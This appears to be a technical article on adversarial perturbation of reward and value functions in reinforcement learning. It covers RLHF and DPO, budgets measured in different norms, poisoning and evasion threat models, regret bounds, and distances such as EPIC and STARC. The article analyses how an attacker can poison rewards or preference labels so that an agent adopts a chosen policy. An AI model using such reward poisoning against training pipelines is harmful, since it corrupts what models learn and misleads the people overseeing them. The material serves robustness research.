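# Norm-Bounded Adversarial Perturbation of Learned Reward and Value Functions

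## Rewards, values and perturbation budgets

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent or learner works out how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The agent tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that earn more reward in the long run. Robots and game-playing programs learn this way, and developers use the same methods in the later stages of training chatbots. In many of these systems, a trained network supplies the reward, and a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Anyone who can alter these networks' training data or inputs can distort their outputs.

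A norm-bounded adversarial perturbation is a size-limited distortion of a learned reward or value function. The adversary looks for the most harmful change whose size, measured in some mathematical norm, stays below a stated number. With this limit, one can try to prove how much harm is possible, which one cannot do for "tampering" in general.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With $\gamma =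 0.9$:

- a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ today;
- a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

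$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An action's value, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. Ma and colleagues prove that, for fixed transition probabilities, every reward function has exactly one matching $Q^*$ and every Q-table has exactly one matching reward function. Any change to the rewards therefore also changes the values.

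The smallest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that always stays has a discounted return of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, so $Q(A, \text{stay}) = 10$. Moving gives up one step of reward, so $Q(A, \text{move}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. State B has the same values. The action gap is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state, which is 1 here.

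A learner rarely knows $P$ and $R$. It can estimate both from a batch of recorded steps and then solve the Bellman equation, which is what the victims in this example do. Or it can estimate Q directly. In Q-learning, after each step with observed reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the learner moves its estimate a little towards a new target, with step size $\eta$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

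The task enters this rule only through $r$, so whoever controls $r$ sets the task.

### Where the rewards come from

In the classic setting, the environment supplies the reward, as a game score or a sensor reading. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, give the example of a drone whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. An attacker who spoofs the GPS signal falsifies the reward without access to the learning software.

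Many tasks have no such score. For example, it is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensors. If people can demonstrate the task, inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward function that explains the demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network, called a reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on its predicted reward while new comparisons kept coming in. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

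To get from comparisons to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers item $y_1$ to item $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

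Preference training for language models usually follows the same two stages and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt, and the action is the answer. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF uses the reward model to train both the policy and a value function, so a distorted reward model can corrupt both.

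Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward function $r$, the best policy under this objective is

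$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $Z(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions only the policy, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

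$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning on preference pairs. The trained policy still contains a learned reward function, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so false labels distort that reward even though there is no separate reward network to inspect.

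### Measuring a change

In the two-state example, Ma and colleagues' attacker aims to make the agent move in both states. The attack changes the four recorded rewards (stay in A, move from A, stay in B, move from B) from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 1, so the vector of changes is (−1, +1, −1, +1). Four measures of its size are in common use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats three of them as members of one family, with the formula $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The fourth, L1, follows from the same formula with $p = 1$. The last column of the table gives the sizes of a different change, which adds 2 to the reward for moving from A and leaves the other rewards alone.

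| Norm | What it measures | (−1, +1, −1, +1) | (0, +2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 4 | 2 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | 2 | 2 |
| L∞ | largest single absolute change | 1 | 2 |

The two changes are the same size in L2, but the spread-out change is smaller in L∞ and larger in L0 and L1. They also have different effects. Under the second change, the best policy is to move out of A and then stay in B. On realistic datasets the norms differ much more. If an attacker shifts each of 10,000 rewards by 0.01, the size of the change is 0.01 in L∞, 1 in L2, 100 in L1 and 10,000 in L0.

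A perturbation budget caps one of these measures and states which quantity the cap applies to. A sup-norm budget caps the L∞ size, so every reward may change but none by more than some Δ. A total budget caps the L1 or L2 size. A fraction budget caps the L0 size as a share of the dataset, sometimes with no limit on how much each affected point may change.

The size of a reward change in these norms does not determine how much harm it does. Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping, an established technique that alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. In the two-state example, their shaped rewards are 0, −1, 0, −1, a change of −1 to every entry, which is the same size as the attack in all four norms. Shaping lowers every Q-value by 10, and staying remains the better action by the same gap of 1. The attack moves each Q-value by only 1 but reverses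 the policy. A bound for a given budget therefore describes the worst change of that size, and most changes of that size may do much less.

Preference learning similarly cannot distinguish between some reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the RLHF objective. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt is a large change in any norm, but it doesn't affect which answers the model learns to give.

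### Changes during training and changes to inputs

An attacker can interfere during training or after it. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays the video game Pong. A test-time attacker alters pixels on the screen, so the trained policy receives a false state $s'$ instead of $s$ and outputs $\pi(s')$, perhaps "down" when it should have gone up. The policy doesn't change, so the agent plays normally again once the attacker stops. A training-time attacker alters the data the agent learns from, which damages the policy itself. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies test-time attacks as evasion and training-time attacks as poisoning in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

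For a reward model, poisoning could mean flipping preference labels before the model trains on them, and evasion could mean wording an answer so that the finished model overrates it. A poisoning budget limits a vector with one entry per reward or label in the dataset, while an evasion budget limits the change to a single input. The two are connected in RLHF because when a policy trains against a finished reward model, the reward model's errors on its inputs become false rewards in the policy's training.

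### Where the norm ball came from

A norm ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a starting point, and its use in this field comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image with the smallest L2 length that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They could treat the new label as an error because they took a small change to mean that the image looked the same, and an image that looks the same normally keeps its correct label.

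Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for the L∞ version. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. They also explained how such small changes could have such large effects. Take a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The L∞ size is still ε, however many inputs there are. (Values, which add up rewards over many steps, allow the same kind of accumulation.)

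Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. They fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations and look for network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the δ in $\mathcal{S}$ that gives the highest loss $L$, and the defender solves the outer minimization. The set $\mathcal{S}$ was meant to capture perceptual similarity between images. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used the L∞ ball for this set but noted that better notions of similarity were needed.

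The ball is only a rough approximation of perception, even for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a large change in any of these norms. Some later work measures distance by comparing a trained network's internal activations, which track human judgements better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) does it for the states that an agent sees. These measures can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse their similarity judgements. The norm definition is still used, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks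 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

It is not obvious what "looks the same" would mean for a reward, which is a single number that nobody looks at in most systems. The argument from precision applies in part. If a reward comes from a sensor with a known error, a change smaller than that error is hard to tell from noise. With human preference labels, a rater's mistake flips the whole label instead of shifting it slightly, and the 10% allowance of Christiano and colleagues suggests a limit on the fraction of labels changed more than a limit on the size of each change. Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the same action in the same state always brings the same false signal, however far that signal is from the true one. A learner that always receives the same number has nothing to compare it with.

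Rewards also have no natural unit, unlike pixels, which have a fixed range. Multiplying every reward in an MDP by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, and Christiano and colleagues routinely rescaled their learned rewards to a constant standard deviation. Readers need to know the range of the rewards or the size of the action gaps to judge how large a budget of Δ = 0.1 is.

A classifier that mislabels a slightly altered panda is wrong because the picture still shows a panda. But a learner given slightly altered rewards may find the best policy for those rewards, and so make no mistake on the problem it received. A small change in rewards can change which behaviour is right. It therefore seems better to treat a norm on rewards as a measure of the attacker's effort or risk of discovery than as a measure of resemblance. Ma and colleagues and Huang and Zhu both include the norm in their formulas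 as an attack cost, though whether it approximates the effort or risk that real attackers face is a separate question.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model must specify the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge, what the attacker can change, and whether the attack responds to the learner. In Ma and colleagues' setting, the attacker can change the recorded rewards but not the recorded states or actions. Huang and Zhu also consider more limited attackers, such as those who can only flip the sign of the signal at certain times or falsify it in some states.

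The attacker may want to cause any damage at all, which researchers often measure as regret, the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Or the attacker may want to induce a particular target policy, $\pi^\dagger$. In either case, one can fix the budget and look for the greatest harm, or fix the harm and look for the smallest change that causes it. The size of a successful attack is an upper bound on the system's robustness. A certificate, meaning a proof that no change within the budget can cause the harm, establishes that budget as a lower bound. Carlini and Wagner note that the proof is much harder to obtain in practice.

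Whether an attack can adapt to the learner depends on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method in advance, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Researchers studying image classifiers usually assume that the defender commits first and the attacker tailors the perturbation to the finished model. Attacks on rewards can fall between these two cases. An attacker can poison a dataset once, before training, with full knowledge of the learning algorithm. An attacker with access to a live reward channel can change the false rewards from step to step as the agent's behaviour changes.

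Huang and Zhu distinguish four classes of attacker knowledge. They use costs to minimise where other authors use rewards to maximise, a difference only of sign.

| Class | What the attacker knows | What the false signal can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and all states and actions so far | state, action and true cost |
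| Peer | what the agent could observe: states, actions and true costs so far | state, action and true cost |
| Ignorant | the stream of cost signals only | true cost |
| Blind | nothing | nothing; the attacker must choose it in advance |

An omniscient attacker knows the cost of actions the agent has never tried, so it can plan the whole attack in advance. A peer attacker has to learn about the environment alongside the agent. The classes don't specify whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which Ma and colleagues list as a separate requirement for their attack.

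In the two-state example, the policies an attacker can induce depend on what it sees and how it can change the rewards. An ignorant attacker can make the agent move everywhere by replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$, since this rule depends only on the reward. No fixed rule of this kind can produce the policy "move out of A, stay in B", because it treats the two rewards for staying alike and the two rewards for moving alike, so the states remain symmetric. A peer attacker, who can see the state, gets that policy by adding 2 to the reward for moving from A. A blind attacker who adds a preset number to every reward does not change the learned policy, since all Q-values shift by the same amount. If the blind attacker can instead overwrite every reward with a constant, the agent has nothing to learn from, but the attacker cannot tell how much of a budget this has used because it never sees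 the true rewards.

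## How far a bounded reward change can move values and decisions

Under a sup-norm budget of Δ, each reward can change by at most Δ, and these changes add up over time, discounted by a factor γ per step. No value therefore moves by more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and a learner that follows the best policy for the false rewards loses at most twice that amount of true return. Both limits have short proofs, and small examples reach them exactly.

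### From rewards to values

For any table $Q$ of Q-values, let $TQ$ be the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over next states, of the highest Q-value in each. The optimal Q-function is the only table that $T$ leaves unchanged. Suppose two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry. Their maxima in each next state then differ by at most $d$, averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. After one application of $T$, the tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$. This property makes $T$ a contraction.

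False rewards $\tilde R$ give a second operator, $\tilde T$, which differs from $T$ only by the reward change, so by at most Δ in any entry. Let $\tilde Q^*$ be the optimal Q-function for the false rewards and $d$ its largest distance from the true $Q^*$. Then

$$d = \|\tilde T \tilde Q^* - T Q^*\|_\infty \le \|\tilde T \tilde Q^* - T \tilde Q^*\|_\infty + \|T \tilde Q^* - T Q^*\|_\infty \le \Delta + \gamma d$$

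and solving for $d$ gives $d \le \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Huang and Zhu prove this for an attacker who falsifies the signal. The argument works equally well for honest errors. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, approximate reward functions with a small set of basis patterns and use the same contraction to bound the resulting error in the optimal values.

If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, the agent collects an extra Δ at every step, so every Q-value rises by exactly $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. This is the largest change in values that an attack can cause when it changes each reward by at most Δ, but it changes no decisions because the ranking of the actions stays the same.

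### From values to regret

To bound the harm, compare two policies under two reward functions. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true rewards and $\tilde\pi$ the best for the false ones, and write $V_R^\pi$ for the value of a policy under rewards $R$. For any fixed policy, the reward change is at most Δ per step, so its value moves by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In every state,

$$V_R^{\pi^*} - V_R^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \Big(V_{\tilde R}^{\pi^*} + \tfrac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big) - \Big(V_{\tilde R}^{\tilde\pi} - \tfrac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

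The last step holds because $\tilde\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under the false rewards. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker can both make $\pi^*$ look worse and make $\tilde\pi$ look better.

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and each reward changed by at most Δ = 0.01, no value exceeds 100, and the attack can move values by at most 1 and cause regret of at most 2. A problem with one state and two actions is enough to reach a regret of 2. If the true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the attacker can make both 0.50 by lowering the first and raising the second by 0.01. A learner that breaks the tie the wrong way earns a discounted total of 49 instead of 51. If the learner breaks ties the right way, the attack works only when the true rewards are slightly closer together, and the regret is then just under 2.

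A regret of 2 out of 100 can be a large loss, because many tasks never offer a return near 100. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, warn that a small loss in discounted reward may not mean near success. In a goal-reaching task, a policy that reaches the goal and a policy that never does can have similar values. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching a goal 100 steps away, and 0 otherwise. That is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ at the start. If an attacker adds 0.01 to the reward for waiting, waiting forever is worth $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, so the agent never sets out. The regret is 0.37, which is well inside the bound but equals the entire return available in the original task.

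### When the error is in the value function

Singh and Yee's own bound concerns an agent that acts greedily on an estimated value function. In each state, it picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimated value of the next state. If the estimate is within ε of $V^*$ everywhere, the agent's regret is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses the action that looks best under its estimated value function. If the estimates are off by up to ε, errors in opposite directions, discounted by one step, can lead it to choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The agent may make a mistake of that size at every step, and the discounted sum of those mistakes gives the bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For an agent that acts on an estimated Q-function with error ε, the corresponding bound is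 $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound to agents that use a measure of risk instead of the plain average over next states.

Chaining the two results gives a much weaker bound than the direct argument, which gave 2. The reward change moves values by at most 1, so ε = 1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss is 198. This is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 100. The calculation also assumes that the agent still sees the true immediate rewards. For agents that do not, Singh and Yee have the bound $(2\gamma\varepsilon + 2\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$, where α is the reward error, and for the poisoned learner this is 200. Going through the value function adds a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it does not use the fact that the value errors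 came from a small change in rewards.

A small error in a value function can cause a large loss if it does not come from a small reward change. Consider a single state with two actions, whose true rewards are 1 and 0, and a discount factor of 0.99. Always choosing the first action has a value of 100, and choosing the second once before returning to the first has a value of 99. An estimate of 99.5 for both actions is off by about half a percent, but an agent that breaks the tie in favor of the second action will choose it forever and lose all 100. The only reward function that produces these Q-values gives each action a reward of $99.5 - 0.99 \times 99.5 = 0.995$, so the second action's reward has risen by 0.995. In general, an attacker who can shift each Q-value by up to ε can reproduce the effect of reward changes as large as $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. A perturbation budget is therefore hard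 to interpret without knowing whether it applies to rewards or to values.

A defender cannot measure ε without knowing $V^*$. Singh and Yee point to a substitute, the Bellman residual δ, which is the largest change to the estimate when the Bellman equation is applied once more. The error ε is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. But a poisoned learner computes δ from poisoned rewards, so once it has solved the problem those rewards define, δ is near zero however far its values are from the true ones.

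If the attacker can change the environment's transition probabilities as well as its rewards, the bound gains a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, consider two MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. The rewards differ by at most β, and so do the transition probabilities, measured by the sum of their absolute differences. The optimal Q-functions can then differ by up to $\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$, which for β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 is 100, the entire range of possible values. The actual change can be a large part of that range. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the attacker adds a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The absolute differences in transition probability sum to 0.01, because 0.005 of probability moves from one outcome to another,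 and the agent's value falls from 100 to 67. An attacker who could only change rewards, by at most 0.01 each, could move the value by at most 1.

### Q-learning on falsified rewards

The bounds so far compare exact solutions of two problems, but a Q-learning agent approaches its solution through small updates. Huang and Zhu show that the agent still converges if the false signals are bounded and the attack is "stealthy", meaning that it always gives the same false signal for the same state and action. The agent's updates are then exactly those of an agent in a different MDP whose true rewards are the false ones, so the usual convergence proof applies. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the unique solution $\tilde Q^*$. Convergence also helps the attacker, because a learner that never settles can't be relied on to keep the policy the attacker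 chose. A learning curve that levels off is therefore no evidence that the rewards are clean. The theorem covers Q-values stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and doesn't extend to deep networks.

Huang and Zhu then study the map from false rewards to the final Q-values. By the contraction argument the map is Lipschitz with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, meaning that a change of size $x$ in the rewards produces a change of at most $x/(1-\gamma)$ in the Q-values. The map is also piecewise linear. As long as the best policy π stays the same, adding $h(s,a)$ to the rewards changes the Q-values by

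$$h(s,a) + \gamma\, P_{sa}^{\top}(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} h_\pi$$

where $P_{sa}$ lists the probabilities of the next states, $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under π, and $h_\pi$ is the change to the rewards of π's own actions. The first term is the immediate change. The second is the discounted sum of all the changes that the agent will meet later while following π. When the attack changes the best policy, the agent meets different changes later, and the slope of the map jumps.

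The two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, shows the jumps. The attacker adds $x$ to the reward for moving out of A and changes nothing else.

| False reward added, $x$ | Best policy | Q(A, move) | Q(A, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | stay in both states | $9 + x$ | 10 |
| 1 to 2.11 | leave A, then stay in B | $9 + x$ | $9.1 + 0.9x$ |
| above 2.11 | move in both states | $5.26x$ | $1 + 4.74x$ |

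When $x$ is small, the agent collects the false reward only once, so each extra unit of $x$ adds 1 to the value of moving. When $x$ exceeds 2.11, the agent gains more by returning to A and collecting the reward every second step, so each extra unit adds 5.26. The Lipschitz limit here is 10 per unit, which the attacker could approach only by raising the reward at every step.

### How much change the best policy can absorb

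The action gap gives a safe region. If the best action in a state leads the runner-up by a gap $g$, a reward change of at most Δ can lower the first by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and raise the second by the same amount. The best action therefore keeps its place whenever

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

and if this holds with the smallest gap of any state, the entire policy is safe.

In the two-state example the gap is 1 in both states, so no change below 0.05 can alter the policy, and this threshold is exact. Suppose the attacker lowers the reward for staying in A to 0.95, raises the reward for leaving it to 0.05, and raises the reward for staying in B to 1.05. Staying in A is then worth $0.95/0.1 = 9.5$, and leaving is worth $0.05 + 0.9 \times 10.5 = 9.5$. If each entry changes by any more than 0.05, the agent leaves. It then loses one step of true reward, for a regret of 1, which equals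 the bound $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ at Δ = 0.05. This attack would be hard to find by looking at each state alone, since it relies partly on a change to B to make staying in A less attractive.

Huang and Zhu apply the same idea to an attacker with a particular target policy. They prove that the attack fails if the change in rewards is smaller than $(1-\gamma)D$, where $D$ is the distance from the true $Q^*$ to the nearest Q-table for which the target policy is best. Forcing a chosen policy can require a much larger reward change than disturbing the true one. In the two-state example, making the agent move in both states takes a sup-norm change of 0.5. They also observe that, for any two policies, there are Q-tables arbitrarily close together where one favours the first policy and the other favours the second. So no single margin holds for all problems, and the protection depends on how far the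 true Q-values of the best actions exceed those of the alternatives.

Long horizons shrink the safe region. With γ = 0.99, the gap in the two-state example is still 1, because the agent loses one step of reward by leaving and can stay put afterwards, but the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Gaps can be much larger where mistakes are irreversible, which offsets the smaller threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, adding 1,000 to every reward is far outside the safe region but leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

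### Large harmless changes and small decisive ones

Constant shifts belong to a much larger family of harmless changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential-based shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

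The potentials cancel along any path, because the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ that the agent gains on entering $s'$ equals, after discounting, the $\Phi(s')$ it loses on the next step. Only the starting term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, remains, and it is the same for every policy. Every Q-value in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the action gaps do not change.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, an attacker can choose the potential $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 1{,}000$. The reward for moving from A to B then rises from 0 to 900, but the reward for staying in B becomes −99 and the reward for moving back to A becomes −1,000. The value of leaving A is $900 + 0.9 \times (-990) = 9$, as it was before, and staying in A is still worth 10. The agent's decisions therefore stay the same even though one reward has changed by 1,000. In the table above, the false reward had no such offsetting penalty, and a bonus of little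 more than 2 sent the agent round in circles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential.

Potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, alone or together, never change which policies are optimal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other transformation can produce a suboptimal policy in some MDP. If the transition probabilities are fixed, moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same also preserves the optimal policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when these three operations turn one into the other.

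"Harmless" here means that the best policy stays the same, but a learner with limited training may never reach that policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with ordinary rewards and initial Q-values set from the potential. An attacker who picks a bad potential therefore gives the learner a bad starting point. A terrible shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). If training stops early, the final policy can be worse as a result.

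A minute change in reward can reverse a choice. If two delivery routes differ in value by a millionth, adding slightly more than a millionth of false reward to the worse route makes the robot take it. The regret is negligible, but the switch still helps an attacker who is waiting on that route. The scale of the rewards matters too. Skalse and colleagues point out that $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ rank all policies in opposite orders, unless $R$ is constant, yet the L2 distance between them can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking $\epsilon$. If a task gives a reward of 0.001 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, swapping the two changes each reward by only 0.001, but an agent that optimizes the swapped rewards earns nothing under the true ones.

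### Distances that remove shaping and scale

Some researchers have built distances between reward functions that ignore the harmless changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

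Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. The averages over actions in $s$ and $s'$ cancel any potential at those states, and the last term cancels constant shifts. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a set of transitions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the result runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

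The EPIC distance separates two changes to the two-state example that have the same size under the ordinary norms. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives an EPIC distance of 0 from the true rewards, while replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ gives a distance of 1. The shaping with a potential of 1,000 also has a distance of 0. The careful attack at the edge of the safe region, which changes three rewards by 0.05 each, has a distance of about 0.04 if the distributions are uniform.

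Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound. The best policy for $R_B$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

under $R_A$, where $K$ measures how much more often the two best policies make some transition than it appears in the comparison set. With a uniform set, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 8 in the two-state example. For the careful attack the bound then comes to at least 36, while no policy can earn more than 10 and the true regret is 1. So the bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but says little about distances of ordinary size.

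EPIC is designed not to use transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but goes to the worst state when it can't. A comparison tied to the training environment could miss that error. But ignoring the transition probabilities also means that EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function gives inaccurate values on inputs so unlike its training data, and proposes a variant that uses the environment's transitions.

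Skalse and colleagues go further by defining a family of distances, called STARC, for a fixed environment. One member replaces the reward for each action with its advantage under a reference policy π, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is the gain from taking that action once before returning to π. It then divides each reward's table of advantages by its norm and measures the distance between the two tables. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so two rewards that are far apart must allow high regret for some choice of policies. Any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies instead of only the optimal ones. The lower bound is possible only because they fix the environment. If actions have no effect on what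 happens next and all earn the same reward, which is essentially Gleave and colleagues' counterexample, every policy does equally well and regret is zero whatever the distance.

The EPIC and STARC distances do not measure how hard an attack is to carry out or conceal. A shaping change of 1,000 has distance 0 under both, but an attacker who can alter a sensor by only 0.01 could not make that change, and a monitor that checks the range of incoming rewards would detect it immediately. A threat model therefore needs a budget on the raw rewards to specify how much the attacker can change them, even when an analysis of harm uses EPIC or STARC to measure the possible effect.

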